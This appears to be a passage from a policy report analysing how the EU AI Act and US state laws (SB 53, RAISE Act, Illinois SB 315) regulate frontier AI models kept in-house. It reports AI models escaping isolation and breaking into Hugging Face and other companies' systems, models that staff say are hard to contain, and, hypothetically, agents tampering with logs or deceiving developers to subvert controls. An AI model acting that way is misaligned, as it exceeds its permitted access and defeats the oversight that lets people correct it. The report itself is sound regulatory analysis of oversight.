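Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that by November many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

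Anonymous sources are hard to evaluate, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. But the claims fit what the companies have published about their own incidents, and neither company disputed them in its response. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

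Anthropic's answer addresses the complaint better. If staff cannot reliably control a model in internal tests, delaying its release protects customers but leaves the model running inside the company, possibly for longer. Mills reports that some who favour keeping frontier models internal would still let outsiders use them through particular products.

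## The EU AI Act and models kept in-house

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and the one with the broadest confirmed role was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Andrš (2026) asks whether the EU's AI Act applies to models that a developer uses but does not release.

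The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers at least some AI that companies keep in-house. Whether it covers an in-house frontier model depends on a few definitions, two exclusions for research and one sentence in the recitals. The EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret these provisions and has not yet ruled on them.

### Supply to the market and own use

The Act has two main triggers. **Placing on the market** means making an AI system or a general-purpose AI model available on the EU market for the first time. Under Article 3, making available means supplying the system or model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. **Putting into service** means supplying an AI system for first use, either to whoever will use it or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose".

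The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", much as machinery law does, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act applies only to products on the market. Suppose a company in Lyon builds an AI system to screen its own job applicants. It puts the system into service when it starts using it, even if no other company ever does. The Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use, so the company will have to manage the system's risks, document it and arrange for human oversight.

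### Duties on systems and duties on models

The Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. A chatbot is a system, and the language model inside it is a general-purpose model, which the developer could also build into a coding agent or a search engine.

The Act regulates AI systems according to their intended use. It bans a few uses, imposes heavy duties on high-risk ones, requires openness about some others and leaves the rest alone. For general-purpose models, the provider's duties depend on what the model can do. All providers must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and all except some open-source providers must also document the model. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than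 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

The Act covers a company's own use more easily for AI systems than for general-purpose models. Article 2(1)(a) applies to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and putting a system into service includes supplying it for own use. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market. To cover an in-house model, a regulator therefore has to argue that keeping a model in-house can amount to placing it on the market. If that argument fails, the Act has a gap in its scope.

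The gap would be unfortunate because the duties most relevant to the Hugging Face break-in, such as evaluation, security and incident reporting, apply to models rather than AI systems. A developer that gives its European engineers an in-house coding agent has probably put an AI system into service, but this creates few duties because writing code is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

### The exclusions for research and testing

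Article 2(8) excludes from the Act any research, testing and development on an AI system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. In the legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) points out that this exclusion covers making a model, not later using it to do other work. The exclusion ends once the company puts the resulting system into service, even if only for its own staff. It is still unclear which activities count as development.

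The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment to gather data. OpenAI intended its July tests to stay isolated, so they fit this definition poorly, although they did affect Hugging Face.

Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company built specifically for scientific research and development and uses for nothing else, so a company that uses one model for both research and customer support cannot rely on the exclusion. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which the Act covers once the system is in service.

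The Act doesn't define scientific research or product-oriented research. Pistillo suggests borrowing from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up a production process. By analogy, training a small model to behave deceptively to study whether safety training removes the deception would be scientific research. Using an AI system to get more out of the company's training chips would be product-oriented.

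The comparison is more useful for judging purpose than scale. Pistillo acknowledges that the Large Hadron Collider is both enormous and scientific. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, summarized an earlier version of the analysis in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which accepts that the European Commission might count AI research on that scale as scientific research. EU privacy law also treats scientific research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. Even purpose can be hard to determine, since a company may use the results of pure research in its next product.

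The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) contains a further exclusion, for models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. If a company never releases a model, all its use of that model comes "before" release. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reads the exclusion alongside the definitions of a provider and of placing on the market, and argues that unreleased models may therefore fall outside the duties for general-purpose models.

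### Recital 97 and purely internal processes

Regulators can use Recital 97 to apply the EU AI Act to some models kept in-house. If a provider builds its own general-purpose model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. The duties on models then apply in addition to those on systems.

But the same recital has an exception for some internal uses. A company must meet four conditions at once:

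1. The model is the company's own.
2. The company uses it for "purely internal processes".
3. Those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to anyone else.
4. The use does not affect the rights of natural persons, meaning human beings as opposed to companies.

Suppose an AI developer uses an unreleased model in the EU to sort its own files. If the files are old invoices and design documents, the use meets all four conditions. If they are staff complaints and the model sets the order in which managers read them, the sorting may affect employees' rights. The Act does not explain how large the effect must be to rule out the exception. Nearly all use of personal data involves somebody's data protection rights, so under a strict reading the exception would cover very little.

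Next, suppose the model writes code for a service that the developer sells. Engineers use the model inside the company, but customers depend on the code, so it is doubtful that the process is purely internal. The developer would also have to show that the model is not essential to the service. Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the new code, would find this difficult. It could argue that its engineers used to write the code themselves and could do so again, but that works only if "essential" means that the service would fail without the model, and the recital leaves this unclear. The exception probably does not cover a model that writes most of a product's code, but it is unclear whether it covers one that suggests an occasional fix.

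The hardest case is a model used only to train its successor, by writing training data and running experiments. The developer does this work to have a better model to sell, perhaps within months, although the use looks purely internal because nobody outside the company receives the model's output. The recital does not specify whether a process can be essential to a product that does not exist yet.

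If the developer lost that argument, it could fall back on the exclusion in Article 3(63), because it is using the model for development and has not placed it on the market. A regulator could reply that the exclusion covers a prototype still under development, not a finished model used for other work. The wording supports either view. Recital 110 lists models "training other models" among the possible systemic risks, so the legislators knew of the risk, but they did not make this use a trigger for the Act's obligations.

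After the exception for internal use, Recital 97 adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, given the harm they could do. Most frontier models are far above the computing threshold for systemic risk. If "always" overrides the exception, a developer could not rely on the exception even for a frontier model that only sorts invoices. "Relevant" could instead mean only the obligations that already apply, but then the sentence would add nothing for models that stay in-house, so the first interpretation is better.

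However, the exception and the sentence about systemic risk appear only in Recital 97, not in the Act's binding articles. Under EU case law, a recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot contradict it. A developer that relies on the recital for an exemption therefore has weaker protection than one that meets the terms of Article 2(6). A regulator that relies on the recital to cover in-house models is also relying on non-binding text.

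### Four readings that would bring internal AI in

Pistillo sets out four ways to read Article 2(1) as covering AI that a developer keeps to itself:

1. **Own use.** A developer puts an AI system into service when it makes the system available to its own staff in the EU. The developer's headquarters can be anywhere.
2. **Use in the developer's own business.** "Placing on the market" could include making a system available in the EU for use in the developer's business, since the definition refers to supply for "use" in a commercial activity and does not require payment.
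3. **Staff in the EU.** The Act covers "deployers" in the EU, and a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, apart from personal use. A foreign developer's European staff could therefore bring its coding agent within the Act by using it.
4. **Output in the EU.** The Act also applies to foreign providers and deployers if someone uses their system's output in the EU. If an AI agent in California produced research that colleagues in Paris then used, this could be enough.

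The own-use reading is the strongest because it requires little more than the definition. The reading based on the developer's own business is the weakest, because few people would say that a company places something on the market by handing it to its own engineers. As Pistillo recognizes, it would also remove most of the difference between the Act's two triggers. Pistillo does find some support for it in other EU laws, including the deforestation regulation, which treats use in a trader's own business as commercial.

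The readings based on staff and output depend on where people use a system, which matters because most frontier developers are American. Under these readings, a developer might avoid the Act by blocking its European offices from using an unreleased model and from receiving its output. Pistillo notes that it is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union", so the developer could not be certain this would work.

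Three of the four readings concern only systems, and the other, based on the developer's own business, needs a further step to cover models comfortably. For models, Pistillo relies mainly on the first part of Recital 97. A model is of little use inside a company until engineers connect it to tools, data and permissions, and the result is an AI system. When the developer puts that system into service for its own staff, the model inside it counts as placed on the market. Pistillo adds that otherwise the Act would cover in-house systems built on weaker, specialized models but leave out those built on the most capable ones, which would be strange.

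Pistillo also considers arguments that the Act does not cover internal deployment of models. The drafters wrote "putting into service" for systems but not for models, and a court may assume the omission was deliberate. Recital 97 links the duties on models to market placement and excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 2(6) exempts purely scientific tools, and Article 2(8) exempts work that precedes deployment. Pistillo concludes that these provisions are consistent, and that the Act exempts development and tools built only for science but covers deployment inside or outside the company.

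This is a reasonable reading of a confusing text, but Pistillo gives too little weight to the exception for purely internal processes, quoting it only in a footnote. That exception is the most direct obstacle to the argument about models. Even if the model duties applied to every in-house model as soon as staff could use it through an AI system, the exception would still have to exempt some of those models. Pistillo's argument is therefore strongest for a model that helps run a product and weakest for one that only helps build the next model.

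Andrš is more cautious and warns companies not to assume that "what stays in-house stays out of scope". The Lawfare analysis connects the issue to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create new versions of themselves without human help, because much of this would take place through internal deployment. Andrš's warning is sound advice for a developer's lawyers, but a regulator would need more than the possibility that the Act applies to fine the developer.

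### The Commission's guidelines

The European Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models through its AI Office. In July 2025 the Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, which set out the interpretation it will use in enforcement but do not bind developers or courts.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that placing a model on the market includes using it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Recital 97 exempts internal use only when neither condition applies, so either one can trigger the duties. Pistillo cites the guidelines as support for a broad meaning of "placing on the market", but they support it only for these kinds of internal process. They would probably cover a model that writes code for a paid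 service, but it is unclear whether they cover one that trains its successor.

The guidelines may also cover some in-house versions of a model because of how they define its life cycle. The Commission starts the life cycle at the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and includes the provider's later work on the model, before and after release. If a developer sells one version and gives its researchers another with weaker safety filters, both may therefore count as the same model, which is already on the market. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout this life cycle.

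This is harder to apply when the developer has not decided whether to release the model. Staff may use a model for weeks before any announcement, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview. If the developer then releases the model in the EU, its duty to manage systemic risk can also cover that earlier period, but if it keeps the model in-house, it may never have had the duty. The Commission had promised to clarify how the duties apply during development, but *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, found no significant explanation in the final guidelines.

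The duty to notify the Commission has the same weakness. A provider must give notice within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, the threshold for systemic risk. This can happen during training. But the Commission describes the duty as covering models "to be placed on the EU market", so a developer that plans to keep its model in-house could argue that the duty does not apply.

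### Internal use in the Code of Practice

The Commission also recognizes a voluntary Code of Practice, which gives developers a way to show that they meet their duties. PPC Land reported in 2025 that Meta would not sign it. The code's chapter on safety and security pays more attention to internal use than the Act does:

- Measure 7.1 asks signatories to report how they have used a model and expect to use it, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. They should also describe the versions they use and how the safeguards differ between them.
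- Measure 7.3 asks how they plan to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models.
- Measure 4.2 commits them to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.
- An appendix lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

The code defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself. A signatory that reports honestly would therefore tell the AI Office a good deal about how its own staff use a covered model. Its report would be a partial version of the inventory that bank supervisors once expected of every bank.

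However, the code only explains how to meet duties under the Act. If the Act does not cover a model, a developer can follow the code for all its products and leave that model out of its reports. Signing the code also doesn't guarantee compliance with the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that only harmonized standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and that the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

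### Enforcement and amendments in 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers until 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market in August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission used its new powers quickly. Huxiu reports that on 29 August, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many other developers formal requests for information about systemic risk, following the summer's incidents. This was the first enforcement step the Commission had confirmed. These companies all sell models in Europe, so they cannot ignore the requests, though they could still dispute questions about models they have never released.

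The EU has also amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to European Parliament Research, it postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The company in Lyon that screens its own applicants now has until 2 December 2027 to comply. The deadline for systems built into products such as machinery is August 2028. The delay therefore affects the duties that most clearly cover a company's own use of AI. The duties on general-purpose models are already enforceable, but it is much less clear that they cover such use.

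The EU maintains that its rules already give regulators the tools they need. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts question how far those tools extend, particularly since Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. The model had guessed login details that it treated as part of the exercise.

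Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Whether an incident is reportable could depend largely on which models are involved. If a model on the EU market contributes to a serious incident, its provider must report the incident, whatever the status of any research model also involved. If the only model that contributed is one the developer has never released, the Commission may have to win the argument over Recital 97 before it can require a report.

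## United States laws and proposals on internal AI use

California's SB 53 mentions internal use in its binding text, whereas the EU AI Act covers in-house models mainly through a recital. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027, but Congress has not yet passed one. The state laws will give the three governments some information about how developers use their own models, but the public will get much less.

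### Which developers SB 53 covers

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Later rounds of training count towards the total. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, whether or not it plans to release it.

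The heaviest duties and all of the fines apply only to "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The legislature wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier.

However, revenue is a poor measure of size for a company that keeps its models in-house. Suppose a start-up raises $5 billion from investors, trains a model as capable as any on the market and uses it only for its own research. With almost nothing to sell, it would have almost no revenue and would escape every duty that SB 53 places on large developers' internal use. The revenue test therefore makes coverage depend partly on sales, even though the rest of the definition does not. California could correct this, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January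 2027 so that "large" covers "well-resourced" developers.

### What counts as deployment

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A developer can therefore let thousands of employees use a model, and let an organization such as METR test it, without deploying it.

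The definition is less clear about sister companies. SB 53 defines "affiliate" but uses the term only to calculate revenue, so a developer that shares a model with another company in the same group could argue that it has not given the model to a third party.

When a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, its main added duty is to publish a transparency report. Every frontier developer must state basic facts about the model, including its release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that never releases the model does not have to publish this report.

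### Duties that cover internal use

SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The risk can come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model, so the definition also covers risks from models that have not been released.

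A large developer must publish a safety framework, a document that explains how it manages these risks, and must then comply with it. The framework has to cover several matters that arise before release or without it:

- how the developer reviews its risk assessments before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally"
- how it protects unreleased models from theft and tampering, including by its own staff
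- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight

The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and notifies the office in writing.

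The following table shows what SB 53 requires of a large developer for a model it sells and for one it never releases.

| Duty | Released model | Model kept in-house |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report on the model | Yes | No |
| Publish and follow a safety framework that covers it | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of assessments of internal-use risk | Yes, for the developer's own use | Yes |
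| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Get the state's approval before using it | No | No |

These duties improve on a law that applies only once a model is sold, but they depend heavily on what the developer writes in its own framework. SB 53 requires summaries of "any assessment", and the developer decides in that framework when to make one. If the framework calls for an assessment only when a model is much more capable than the last, the developer may have nothing new to summarize for several quarters.

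### Which incidents developers must report

California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. But the definition is narrow. An incident qualifies if theft of a model, tampering with it or loss of control over it leads to death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. It also qualifies if a model, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

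OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face might not have met this definition. Nothing public suggests that anyone was hurt or that the damage came close to $1 billion. The models escaped their isolation during a hacking test, but an escape does not necessarily involve deception, and OpenAI could dispute what the test was designed to elicit. Herbosch concluded that the same incident was reportable under the EU AI Act. The definition is too narrow because it may leave out the best-known accident involving an internal model.

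Employees may also provide information. SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties who saw an agent tampering with its logs would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of violations.

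### How the legislature weakened the bill

Earlier versions of SB 53 would have given the public more information about internal use. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the final amendments removed risk assessments for internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and replaced them with confidential summaries. The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

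The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had also backed annual audits by outside firms from 2030, a date meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law does not require audits. According to a later committee analysis, the trade group TechNet was among those that at one stage opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

A $1 million fine is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, though a developer may care more about a public lawsuit. Only the state's attorney general can sue to recover the fine.

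### New York's RAISE Act

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and then replaced most of the text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version copies many of California's definitions word for word, including its definition of "deploy" (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). A developer that never releases a model will therefore not have to produce a transparency report on it in New York either.

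New York is stricter than California in several ways. A large developer's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each risk, whereas California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" each one. The developer can depart from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries only if the state agrees. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred.

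A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme. It can share the internal-use summaries with other government bodies, while California's text explicitly allows such sharing only for incident and employee reports. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the department may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements. New York could therefore use regulations to ask for more information about internal use without passing a new law.

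Registration is the most important difference for in-house models. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. This requirement is close to one triggered by use, because it applies even to a company that runs a model only for itself. But the statement lists the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and doesn't have to list its models.

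The RAISE Act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. If a developer trains a model in Texas and only its San Francisco staff use it, the Act probably does not apply. If engineers in its Manhattan office also use the model, New York could argue that the developer operates it partly in the state.

### Illinois adds an audit

The Illinois House of Representatives passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026. Dunne (2026) describes it as the only US law that requires AI developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices, and says the three state laws appear to be coordinated.

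The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must report on whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, on any important deviations, and on the quality of its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

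Because the framework has to cover internal use, the audit should cover it too. Illinois therefore comes closer than the other states to the effective challenge that bank supervisors want, since its law addresses the auditor's competence and incentives. But the auditor checks compliance, so a developer that perfectly follows a weak framework could receive a clean report. The auditor also cannot stop the developer from using a model.

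The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some duties, including the framework and audit requirements, start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The duty to send internal-use summaries has no later start date, so it apparently begins a year before Illinois requires the framework that should explain how the developer assesses the risk.

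| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, unless the state agrees to another schedule | Every three months, unless the state agrees to another schedule |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
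| Registration of large developers | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A company that fails to register in Illinois faces a separate penalty of only $1,000 a day.

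John Bailey compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument for reporting over fixed technical standards. It is a less persuasive defence of how the state laws treat internal use, because much of the reporting goes to a state agency rather than the public.

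### What the public knows about compliance

California's system has been running for almost a year, but outsiders have little evidence of how well developers comply with its rules on internal use. The internal-use summaries that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must restrict access to officials with a specific need to know. From 1 January 2027, the office must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, with the details anonymized and combined. The report does not have to include anything about the internal-use summaries, including how many the office received.

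The public can read the frameworks, the transparency reports on released models and whatever else developers choose to publish. Anthropic's risk reports cover its internal models in more detail than SB 53 requires it to publish. METR found that some of the evidence in the February report was weak, and an official who received only a summary would have been much less likely to notice this.

Outsiders can use a developer's framework to challenge its conduct, but this is harder when the model stays in-house. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disagreed, and the dispute was partly about ambiguous wording in the framework. The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had released the model and published a safety report on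 it. If OpenAI had kept the model in-house, the group would have had nothing to compare with the framework.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, discusses how California should implement SB 53. It describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while empowering the government to verify their claims. It says California still has to make several decisions well, including how much detail frameworks should contain and how officials should sort incident information. It also concludes that the state must strengthen the organizations that evaluate AI, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

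So far, SB 53 has relied much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. Under the act, the Office of Emergency Services has no right to enter a developer's premises, test its internal models or demand the data behind its summaries. The attorney general can sue over a false statement, but first needs a reason to suspect that it is false.

Expertise is also scarce. One of the Carnegie report's writers has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, but another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. To check developers' claims, the state will have to compete with them for staff.

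### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper compared rules from 2025 and found three gaps that affected SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU's rules and a federal bill. They did not cover the Illinois law, which came later.

California and New York both require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could refer to the number of users, the length of use, the model's connections to other systems or how much the company relies on its work. For example, a developer might let 50 researchers try a model and then add 50 more each week. After six months most of the company would depend on the model, although no single week's increase would have looked like a decision to use it extensively.

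Another gap arises because developers assess models at fixed times, but the models change between assessments. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a developer assesses in January and then retrains, connects to new tools and adds to new workflows throughout February. By March it may be able to do much more than the January version. SB 53 lets the developer set its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures, so the developer can treat each small change as unimportant. The developer may also turn one assessed model into several versions, which then change in different ways.

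Product law partly solves the problem of regulating a system that keeps changing, because customers often want a stable version and the manufacturer has to decide when to release the next one. An in-house model may have no such versions. Quarterly summaries help, but the model could change every day between them.

The remaining gap is that regulators lack information. A regulator cannot easily tell whether a company is covered without knowing how much computing power the company has used, but it may have no authority to demand that figure until it knows the company is covered. Registration in New York and Illinois will help identify developers if they register, but it won't reveal which models they run or what those models can do. The summaries contain the developer's conclusions rather than its evidence, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way to verify them in either California or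 New York.

Some of the gaps are easier to close than others. New York's new office could probably clarify "extensively" in a regulation. From 2028, Illinois's auditors should be able to see some of the evidence behind the summaries. Continuous change is the hardest problem, because even a good auditor who visits once a year will see only what the developer has recorded between visits.

### One report for three sets of rules

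The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has proposed improving the reports without waiting for new laws. Its guide, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, describes a single type of report intended to satisfy SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice.

The main difference from the states' default schedule is timing. Whenever a developer put a substantially more capable or riskier model into internal use, it would have to write a report arguing that the model was safe to use. On a quarterly schedule, a model like Mythos Preview could go from first internal use to public announcement before the state received its next summary. A report tied to the start of internal use would arrive while officials could still ask questions.

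The scheme divides risk into three factors and two threat vectors, one of which is an insider who misuses the model. Harm requires all three factors and at least one vector. A developer could therefore argue that a model is safe by showing that, for each vector, at least one factor is missing. The guide lists indicators for each combination, so officials could compare companies' reports more easily than free-form summaries.

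Developers would generally report only on their most capable or riskiest internal model, which keeps the work manageable. They would send information about insider threats to regulators confidentially, since a public list of weaknesses could help a thief. The guide is sensible, but it is voluntary and lets the developer decide when a new model is "substantially" riskier. Someone with access to the developer's evidence would still have to check that decision.

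### Proposals for a federal law

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would give officials much deeper access than any of the states do. It would require developers of advanced AI to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and models on request. This duty could apply to a company that never releases anything. However, Kwon and Casper point out that the department would have to know which company to ask, and the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment does not cover models that stay in-house.

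In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a blueprint for a federal framework that OpenAI published the same week. OpenAI called for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into national law. The effect on internal use would depend on which parts Congress copied. Developers would still have to assess and report internal risks if Congress copied all of SB 53, but they would have no obligations for models they never released if it copied only the transparency reports.

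Anthropic has also drafted a bill. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that Politico had published the confidential text on 16 October, and that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would be especially hard to prove for an in-house model, because much of the evidence would be on the developer's computers. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording was not precise enough and that it would revise the text.

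Others want the government to have more power to investigate. After the summer's containment failures, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, said voluntary reports had "proven insufficient". Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, the power to investigate serious cases, and greater visibility into internal deployments. The power to investigate would be more valuable than mandatory reporting, since all three states already require incident reports but rely mainly on the developer's account of what happened.

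### The case against the state laws

R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* argues that detailed transparency reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses and impose a heavy compliance burden. The state laws address part of this objection by letting developers redact what they publish and by keeping the internal-use summaries confidential. The summaries still create some risk, because a thief who broke into a state agency might find several developers' assessments in one place. That is a reason for the agency to have good security, and perhaps to inspect the most sensitive evidence at the developer's office instead of keeping copies.

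A second objection is that one state can end up regulating the whole country. In Reason, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute compares state laws to laboratory experiments and says that "once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment." Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute expects any comprehensive AI regulation in California to become the national standard in practice, because so many AI companies have their headquarters there. He is largely right about safety frameworks, since a developer is unlikely to write a separate one for each state. But an accident at a developer in San Francisco could also harm people in other states, whether or not California regulates.

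President Trump has argued that states will create a patchwork of 50 regimes, which would be particularly hard on start-ups. This argument is weaker for frontier AI laws than for AI laws in general, because California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions, and their duties on internal use apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Developers will still face three agencies, two deadlines for reporting incidents and one audit, and more states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of an emerging consensus on safety frameworks.

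### Could federal law override the states?

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law, so the administration would need to persuade a court that a law is invalid or persuade Congress to override it. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported in June that Congress had stalled while the states went ahead, often with narrower bills than those governors had earlier rejected.

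The states have partly prepared for a federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. California and New York may also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's if it is at least roughly as strict, but developers would still have to send the internal-use summaries. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal regime more broadly, but only if that regime also required equivalent independent audits.

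Congress could remove these protections by overriding the state laws completely. If a federal law replaced them with duties that began at deployment, and defined deployment as release to outsiders, it would exempt internal use, possibly without Congress ever debating the exemption. It would also end the only American reporting duties written specifically for internal use of frontier models.

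## Whether the reasons for exemptions hold for frontier AI

If Congress exempted internal use of frontier models, developers could point to many other in-house tools that escape some regulation. But regulators exempted those tools for particular reasons, which may not apply to AI.

| Case | What triggers the duties | What in-house tools escape | Main reason | Who checks |
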